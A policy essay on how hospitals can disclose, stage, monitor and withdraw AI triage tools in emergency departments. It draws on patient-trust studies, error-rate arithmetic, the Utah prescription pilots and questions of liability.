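Patients also judge the clinician who uses the software. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including an emergency visit for a detached retina, and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

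In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust was 5.28 without AI and 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images. It fell to 5.00 when AI also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, varied whether the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points when the doctor looked at the images and the output together. When the doctor judged first, the drop was 0.18 points, which could be due to chance. The effects did not differ detectably between the emergency and the other visits.

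These are small drops on a seven-point scale, and the participants were healthy, mostly students with jobs, averaging about 25 years old. An 80-year-old with chest pain may react differently. The preference for a doctor who judges first also doesn't make that order safer, since the experiments with clinicians showed that judging first can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which AI checks a professional's work. They showed 166 people a simulated scan of a leg for blood clots. Participants rated the technician as more expert when AI checked every step automatically than when the technician asked for a check or worked without AI. Part of the difference may be because the technician without AI kept looking things up in a reference book, which probably made them seem less expert. The AI in the simulation also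 never made a mistake.

When the technician made errors, people trusted the technician less, even though the errors were caught and the scan turned out well. Their trust in the AI didn't change detectably. A triage nurse who tells a patient "the software noticed something I missed" might therefore lose some of that patient's trust even though the arrangement worked as intended. This gives nurses a reason not to mention the software, so a hospital should make disclosure routine instead of leaving it to each nurse.

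### Four things a patient might be owed

A hospital deciding what to tell patients should consider more than what they want to know. Patients may also be owed information because it lets them consent, correct a mistake or object to a low priority, or simply because they deserve an honest account. A disclosure policy based on any of these reasons has to be workable when the emergency department is crowded and a patient arrives unconscious and without identification.

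Consent requires that a patient understands what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse. She can't sensibly refuse triage, because she would still need a place in the queue. She could refuse software that only advises a nurse, since the nurse can assess her without it, but she would give up any protection it offers against the nurse's mistakes. Refusal gives her much less control if software reorders the radiology queue, because other people's flagged scans would still go ahead of hers even if a radiologist ignored her scan's score.

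Patients disagree about whether hospitals should ask for consent before AI analyzes their data. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, held online focus groups with 42 US patients. Some wanted to consent every time, some thought one broad consent was enough, and one wrote "I could not care less". Participants were more concerned about consent when a third party might get their information. A hospital can ask about sharing data with third parties later, when the patient is well enough to think about it.

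Unconscious patients can't consent to treatment, but doctors treat them anyway because delay could kill them and they would presumably want help. The same argument justifies using software to help triage them, but only if the hospital has good evidence that the software helps. Consent is therefore a weak safeguard in emergency triage, and a hospital can't use it to make up for poor evidence.

Patients could still take part in advance, for example through a citizens' jury on where to set the tool's cut-offs. They wouldn't all agree, since in Busch and colleagues' survey 46.5% preferred AI that almost never misses a diagnosis but often raises false alarms, while 36.3% preferred AI that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis.

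**Correcting wrong inputs** is a better reason to give patients details about their own case. A patient often knows that a diagnosis in her record is wrong or out of date. To correct it, she needs to know which facts the software used, but not how it combined them. A nurse could read the main entries back: "You're 28, you've had stomach pain since this morning, and you have no medical problems. Is that right, and is there anything else?" The patient might then mention that her period is late, even though the software has no field for it. If this takes ten seconds per patient, a nurse who sees 15 patients an hour would spend two and a half minutes of each hour on it.

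A paramedic or relative may be able to check the unconscious man's entries. If nobody can, the software should treat missing facts as missing, not as normal, and staff should ask him when he wakes up. Patients who are awake can't check everything either. For example, they usually can't tell that an oxygen probe has slipped. One reason not to publish every cut-off is that more patients will report a pain score of 8 if they know it moves them up the queue. Heart rate cut-offs don't have this problem, because the rate is measured and not reported by the patient.

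**Contesting a low priority** helps a patient only if it happens quickly. She may eventually get an explanation from the hospital under European law, but by then she will have been treated or harmed. In the waiting room, she needs someone who can reassess her and change her priority. She can report a new symptom, such as pain spreading to her shoulder, without understanding the software.

Rechecks take time. If five of the 20 people waiting ask for one and each takes three minutes, the nurse spends 15 minutes on rechecks, enough time to triage nearly four new patients. Moving a patient up is fair to the others if she is sicker than her triage level indicated, but the people who complain most effectively aren't always the sickest. A confused man or a woman who doesn't speak the local language may sit quietly while getting worse. A department should therefore recheck everyone at set intervals,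 as well as anyone who asks. Patients who don't know their scans are in a reordered queue can't contest their place, so their doctors have to do it for them.

**Respect** is a reason to explain even when the explanation changes nothing. A person who waits three hours while others go ahead of her deserves to know that the order was based on urgency and that nobody forgot her. This reason holds up better in an emergency than the others because the explanation can come later. Staff can't explain anything to an unconscious man while they are trying to save him, but they can tell him or his family afterward. Some of Stroud and colleagues' participants suggested putting the information in the written summary patients get after a visit.

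### Is a clinician's account enough?

There is a good case that patients don't need an explanation from the software, as long as a responsible clinician explains the decision. Patients already rely on doctors and nurses whose reasoning they can't fully follow. A nurse can answer questions, notice that the patient hasn't understood, and change the triage level if the patient persuades her. Written explanations from AI might do harm, since laypeople tend to follow them even when the AI is wrong.

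Many patients seem to want a doctor to make the final decision and explain how AI contributed to it. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 72.9% preferred that doctors and AI diagnose together and the doctor make the final decision, assuming both were about equally accurate. Only 4.4% wanted AI to decide alone. Of Stroud and colleagues' 42 participants, 31 thought it important that a clinician explain how they had used the AI's result to make a decision. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that patients trusted the human expert, not the system. Even the UK jurors who accepted an unexplained kidney match thought a doctor should tell the patient and answer questions.

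A clinician can honestly explain only a decision she has actually made. If a nurse accepts a recommended triage level within two seconds and is later asked why, she will probably think of something plausible, such as normal vital signs. Her explanation may then have as little to do with the decision as a language model's written reasons can have to do with its output. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* makes the related argument that the doctor's duty to inform assumes a relationship between two people, in which the advice is based on the doctor's own expertise. Once AI contributes to the decision, the doctor no longer has sole authority over what she is explaining.

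A clinician also can't tell a patient the software's reason without knowing it. If the software lowered a patient's priority because of her 17 previous visits, the nurse might believe the reason was the patient's normal heart rate.

If a clinician has assessed the patient and would defend the triage level without mentioning the software, her explanation should be enough. This includes cases where she has used an acuity tool properly. But if software reordered the queue before anyone looked, no clinician made that decision, so patients should be told that software set the order and how to get a person to review their case sooner.

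### A notice for the waiting room

The left column below is a notice that a hospital could post on the wall and print on its arrival form if it uses an acuity tool that advises nurses. The figure of 12 in 100 is invented, and a hospital would use its own.

| Notice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| We treat the sickest patients first, so people who arrive after you may go in before you. | Explains triage, which many patients don't understand |
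| A nurse will assess you. Software will suggest how urgent your case is, and the nurse will decide. | Discloses the software and identifies who is responsible |
| The software uses your age, symptoms, medical problems, and measurements such as your heart rate. Tell us if we have anything wrong. | Lets patients correct the inputs |
| We sometimes get it wrong. Last year, we gave too low a priority to 12 in every 100 patients who turned out to be critically ill. | Gives evidence, and a reason to speak up |
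| If you don't want us to use the software, tell the nurse. You won't lose your place. | Allows refusal without a penalty |
| If you feel worse or think you can't wait, tell any member of staff. A nurse will check you again. | Lets patients contest their level while it matters |
| You or your family can ask us later how we used the software in your care. | Covers people who were too ill to read the notice |

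Every line has to be true even on the busiest night. If nurses have no time to decide for themselves, the second line is false. A hospital that can't triage without the software shouldn't offer patients a choice. If software reorders the radiology queue, the second line would have to be something like "Software decides which scans our doctors look at first."

Removing the line about mistakes may not reassure patients, though some managers will want to do so because it could frighten people. In Bracic and colleagues' study, people who got no information about the AI's training data were no keener on a visit than those who learned that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients. Patients whom the system misses have the greatest need to come back to the desk, and a notice that implies the system is always right would discourage them.

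A hospital should test the notice on its own patients before printing it. Of the 42 people in Stroud and colleagues' focus groups, 34 had at least a bachelor's degree, and some of them still worried that labels for AI would be confusing. Some people will ignore the notice, which is fine. In Aachen, 16% of patients didn't want to be told about AI in any of the listed areas.

### Two sentences for a patient at level 4

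A man of 34 has twisted his ankle. The software suggests level 4, and the nurse has examined him and agrees. She could say:

> "The software suggested level 4 and I agree, because your heart rate, breathing and oxygen are normal and you'll probably only need an X-ray. If I've got anything wrong, or your foot goes cold or numb, tell anyone at the desk and a nurse will check you again right away."

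He learns from the first half of the first sentence that software was involved and that a person takes responsibility for the result. The second half gives reasons he can understand and partly check. They are the nurse's reasons, and she doesn't claim they are the software's. To say what the software did, she needs a faithful explanation of its output, which she may not have.

With the second sentence, she invites him to correct the facts and tells him what should worry him. A cold or numb foot could mean the injury has affected the blood supply or a nerve, which would make it urgent. For a patient with abdominal pain, she would name different signs, such as fainting or pain in the shoulder. "Come back if you feel worse" is easier to remember, but a patient who expects an injured ankle to hurt more may not realize that numbness matters.

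She should avoid telling him that he is fine, because a triage level is not a diagnosis. She also has no reason to give him the software's estimate, because a 2% chance of admission would mean little to him and wouldn't help him decide when to come back to the desk. The two sentences take about 20 seconds to say, which is a noticeable part of a four-minute assessment, but she would have to tell him most of it even if the hospital had no software.

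## Setting the tool's authority and monitoring it

A hospital that buys a triage tool has to decide how much the tool may do without a nurse's agreement. It can extend that authority in steps, and ask for evidence gathered on its own patients before each one.

1. In a silent trial, the tool makes recommendations about real patients, but nobody treating those patients sees them.
2. The tool then advises nurses, who choose every triage level.
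3. The tool acts alone on narrow groups of patients for whom it has proved safe.
4. If results cross limits that the hospital set in advance, the tool goes back a step or the hospital switches it off.

The choice at each step rests on three error rates: staff alone, the tool alone, and staff with the tool.

### Three error rates

Suppose nurses working without the tool assign the wrong triage level to 120 of 1,000 patients, and the tool alone gets 100 wrong. When the nurses see its recommendations, they correct 20 of its errors but wrongly override 10 correct recommendations. That leaves 90 errors, so this department does best when the tool advises and the nurses decide.

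If the nurses had made only 80 errors by themselves, the same tool would have made triage worse, even though their review still improved on its recommendations. A vendor could report that "clinician review cut errors by 10%" whether the tool had made triage better or worse.

Review can also do harm. In the example, the nurses corrected 20% of the tool's errors but wrongly changed 1.1% of its correct recommendations (10 of 900). The first row of the table uses these numbers, and the other rows vary them.

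| Tool's errors per 1,000 | Errors nurses correct | Errors nurses add | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| 20 | 4 | 11 | 27 |

In the last row, the nurses correct and spoil recommendations at the same rates as in the first, but the tool is better, so there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the tool gets fewer than about 53 patients in 1,000 wrong. Nurses might override a better tool less often, so a hospital should measure the rates again after an update.

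A simple count also treats all errors as equal, so a hospital should work out the three rates separately for critically ill patients.

### What Mount Sinai and Microsoft measured

Published studies rarely supply the third rate, because they tend to compare staff with a tool that the staff never saw.

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York to predict whether each adult would need admission. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model was right 85.4% of the time. Combining their predictions did not improve on the model alone. At the same cut-off, the combination was 86.2% accurate and the model was 86.7% accurate.

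The hospitals did not admit 80.6% of these patients, so a program that predicted no admissions would have come within about a percentage point of the nurses' accuracy. At the cut-off that gave the model its 86.7% accuracy, it missed more than half of the patients whom the hospitals admitted.

The result for the combined predictions doesn't show that nurses have nothing to add. The study combined them by a computed vote, and no nurse saw the model's prediction or reconsidered her own. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, a majority required both, so a nurse could remove a patient from the model's list but not add one. The model already relied on nurses, since its inputs included their notes and the triage levels they had assigned. A hospital that replaced its nurses because of this study would lose some of the model's most useful data.

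Needing admission is also different from being urgent. In the model's historical data, about half of admitted patients were at level 3, while 35% of level 1 patients were not admitted. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), a summary for clinicians, calls the model a triage tool, but the study measured neither triage nor workload. Mount Sinai plans to test the model in live use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*.

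Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* concerns diagnosis. Its system, MAI-DxO, chooses what to ask about a patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 80% of simulated emergency department cases, compared with 47% for physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a smaller gap in a separate study, 67% for an OpenAI model and 55% for physicians.

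These large differences suggest that software could help doctors a great deal later in an emergency visit, but they are much weaker evidence about triage. A simulated patient doesn't get worse while a blood test is running, and nobody is queuing behind her. A triage nurse usually has no test results, and she doesn't need the exact diagnosis. If she suspects a burst appendix in a woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, she can still correctly choose level 2. The Microsoft study compared physicians with the system, so it also can't show how physicians would use the system's advice.

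Microsoft's next planned study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is close to a silent trial. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

### Running a silent trial

A silent trial, in which the tool runs but nobody sees its advice, often reveals ordinary faults first. The tool may read temperatures in the wrong unit, or receive the main complaint ten minutes after the nurse has finished triage. The trial also gives the hospital its cleanest measure of the tool's accuracy, because the unseen advice can't influence who goes to intensive care.

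The rate for staff alone is harder to measure fairly, because nurses may take extra care when they know researchers are scoring them. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using predictions that nurses had already recorded at 134,891 visits in Ontario. A hospital can likewise use triage records from before it announced the trial. It will also need experienced clinicians to judge the right triage level for a random sample of patients, because outcomes such as intensive care don't capture every urgent case.

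The trial should last until it includes enough critically ill patients to estimate the under-triage rate. With 300 of them, a measured rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 25%. A department that sees 150 a month would need two months to reach that number.

The hospital should decide in advance what happens if the tool estimates a 60% risk for a man whom the nurses have put at level 4. The evaluators may be the only people who know about the estimate. If they alert the nurse, the trial is no longer entirely silent, but leaving him in the waiting room for the sake of cleaner data would be hard to justify.

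The hospital can measure the third rate once nurses see the advice. It can estimate this rate early by running a test with seeded errors, and it can check during a busy shift whether nurses are still making the decisions.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a useful model of staged oversight, although it concerns prescriptions and not triage. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized a pilot of its AI-powered prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The AI can issue a patient's first acne prescription, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

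- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it;
- up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward;
- after that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah can make such arrangements because its AI office may adjust a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period. The office has to work with the agency that regulates the field to do this, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

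In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in six or seven of every 100 cases. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, TechTarget reports. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, though the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the pilot as too new for firm conclusions and still in its first phase, in which a practitioner authorizes every request.

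Accounts of that first phase differ on how the reviews are counted. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. A quota for each category is much safer, because with a single total, a rarely used drug might come up only twice before the AI starts to act alone. A triage tool needs separate quotas for chest pain, abdominal pain and injuries for the same reason.

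An emergency department shouldn't copy Utah's numbers. If 100 reviews turn up no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 3%. That may be acceptable for acne, where a poor choice of cream usually means some weeks of irritated skin. But if 3% of emergency patients are critically ill, the first 100 visits would include only about three such patients, and the department would need about 3,300 visits to see 100 of them.

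### Letting the tool act alone

A hospital might let the tool send some patients straight to the fast-track area, such as adults under 50 with an injured ankle or wrist and normal vital signs. The hospital should first write down the criteria, then count how often the tool was wrong about patients who met them while it was only advising. If it made no dangerous errors in 3,000 such patients, the true rate of dangerous errors is probably below 1 in 1,000. The same result in 3,000 low-risk patients of all kinds would be less reassuring, because only 40 of them might have had chest pain, too few to show that the tool is safe for patients with that complaint.

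The Mount Sinai figures show how narrowly limiting the software's authority can work for a different decision, reserving a hospital bed. When the model estimated at least a 30% chance of admission, about 61% of patients were admitted, so automatic reservations would have held many beds for people who went home. When it estimated 90% or more, 354 of 368 patients were admitted. A hospital could let the software reserve beds automatically for this second group and leave the rest to staff. This would cover only about one patient per hospital per day, but a wrong reservation would do little harm.

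Staff should keep checking a random sample of the patients whom the tool handles alone, since nobody else will notice its mistakes. Hospitals in Europe must also determine whether data-protection law allows the tool to handle patients alone.

### What to log

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, the inputs, the software version and the cut-offs | Whether an error came from a bad reading, an update or the model |
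| The nurse's final level and how long she took | Whether she had time to judge the advice |
| Each override, up or down, with a reason from a short menu | Facts that the tool lacks |
| Later intensive care, emergency surgery, death or return visit | Which recommendations and overrides were wrong |
| Age, sex, race, language and psychiatric history | Groups for whom the tool does worse |
| Outages and missing recommendations | How staff perform without the tool |

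Overrides are more informative when the hospital links them to patient outcomes. Suppose nurses raise 60 patients from level 3 to level 2 in a month, and 15 of them (25%) need critical care, compared with 3% of those left at level 3. The nurses are probably noticing something the tool misses. Part of the gap may arise because doctors watch level 2 patients more closely, so someone should read the 15 charts.

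The recorded reasons can help the hospital decide what to fix. If nurses keep choosing "possible pregnancy" for patients with abdominal pain, the tool needs a field for it. If they keep choosing "looks worse than the numbers", no extra field will help, and the hospital has a good reason to keep a nurse involved in the decision.

An override log doesn't record the tool's errors that nurses accepted, so the hospital has to find those by starting from patient outcomes. Each week, someone could list the patients triaged at levels 3 to 5 who went to intensive care within a day, then check what the tool had recommended and whether the nurse had agreed.

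### How soon a problem shows

Suppose a department sees 150 critically ill patients a month and normally under-triages 20% of them, or 30. This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 4.9. If the rate rises to 30%, the expected number is 45, about three standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large, so it would stand out within a month.

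The hospital still has to choose the number that triggers a response. With a limit of 45, a department whose rate has really risen to 30% has only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching the limit in the first month. Lowering the limit to 40 raises that chance to about 84%, but results in a false alarm roughly once every three years.

Problems in smaller groups take much longer to detect. Suppose 15 of the 150 patients need an interpreter. If their under-triage rate rises from 20% to 30%, the number under-triaged each month rises from three to four or five. But even at 20%, chance alone would produce five or more in about one month in six. The department needs about ten months to collect 150 such patients, and by then it will have under-triaged about 15 more of them than usual. The monthly count for all patients would rise only from 30 to 31 or 32, which is too small a change to notice.

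Ten similar hospitals that use the same version could pool their results to get 150 such patients a month. Staff at a single hospital can read the chart of every critically ill patient in the group who got too low a triage level, without waiting for statistical proof. They should expect some false alarms, because checking ten groups every month means 120 comparisons a year. They should therefore investigate a warning about one group before switching the tool off.

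### Limits and withdrawal

The hospital should set its limits before the tool goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the results. For the department above, it might decide that:

- 40 under-triaged critically ill patients in a month trigger a chart review within a week;
- a second such month returns the tool to silent running;
- a death after the tool wrongly lowered a patient's priority goes to the clinical lead the same day;
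- a new software version or record system means another silent trial, even if a short one.

Someone on every shift also needs the authority to switch the tool off, so that staff can respond to a fault at night or on a weekend without waiting for a committee.

Withdrawing the tool can also increase errors. If staff make 90 errors per 1,000 patients with the tool and 120 without it, a department with 5,000 visits a month makes 150 more errors each month the tool is off. A limit so strict that the department often withdraws a good tool would harm patients.

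### Loss of skill and downtime

Switching the tool off is safe only if nurses can still triage well without it. The best-known evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help find polyps. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

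The study compared periods of only three months each, a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so something else may have contributed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. AI usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier.

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) also describes the risk of "never-skilling", in which trainees who start out with AI never develop the skill. A junior nurse who has always seen a suggested level may have little practice at choosing one. Neither work studied triage nurses, so we can only guess how quickly their skill would fade.

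Suppose nurses' own error rate rises from 120 to 150 per 1,000 after two years with the tool. During an eight-hour outage with 120 arrivals, they would make 18 errors instead of about 14. The greater harm would probably come on ordinary days, because nurses whose judgment has weakened also catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. If they corrected only 8 of its 100 errors instead of 20, and still added 10 of their own, 102 errors would remain, two more than without their review.

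A hospital could limit the loss by hiding the tool's recommendation on one shift in ten. This would give nurses regular practice at triaging without it and keep the rate for staff alone up to date. It would also prepare them for outages, when they need a printed triage scale and a way to record triage levels on paper.

Partial failures are more dangerous than complete ones because they are harder to notice. If the tool loses its connection to the vital-signs monitors, it should show no recommendation, because a default of level 3 would look like advice. When the system comes back, a nurse should recheck the patients still waiting before the software reorders them.

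### Who is liable

Few courts have ruled on harm involving medical AI, so the law is unsettled. In the United States, clinicians are generally liable if they cause harm by giving worse care than a reasonably careful professional would. A court considers advice from software as part of the circumstances, but clinicians must still meet that standard.

A nurse who accepts the software's suggestion of level 3 for a patient with blue lips could therefore be at fault. If the error came from something she couldn't have noticed, such as a model that treats asthma as protective, the patient would have a better claim against the maker, or against the hospital for choosing the tool or failing to monitor it. The hospital is usually also liable for its employees' negligence.

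If the nurse overrides correct advice, the log will show that she had a warning. Her best protection is a reason recorded at the time, such as "oxygen rechecked, 97%". *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) suggests how jurors might react. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. Staff who expect this reaction have a reason to act on every alarm, even those they believe are false, which makes other patients wait longer.

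The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that a defect is likely. A maker whose model nobody can interpret may therefore find it harder to defend against a claim.

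When a tool acts alone, there is no nurse's decision to examine, and any claims will be against the hospital and the maker. Before allowing this, the hospital should check whether its insurance covers automated decisions and whether the vendor's contract makes it pay for the tool's errors. Its monitoring records may also become evidence. If they show that it set a limit of 40, counted 45 and did nothing, it would be in a weak position, but if it had never counted, it would struggle to show that it had supervised the tool at all.
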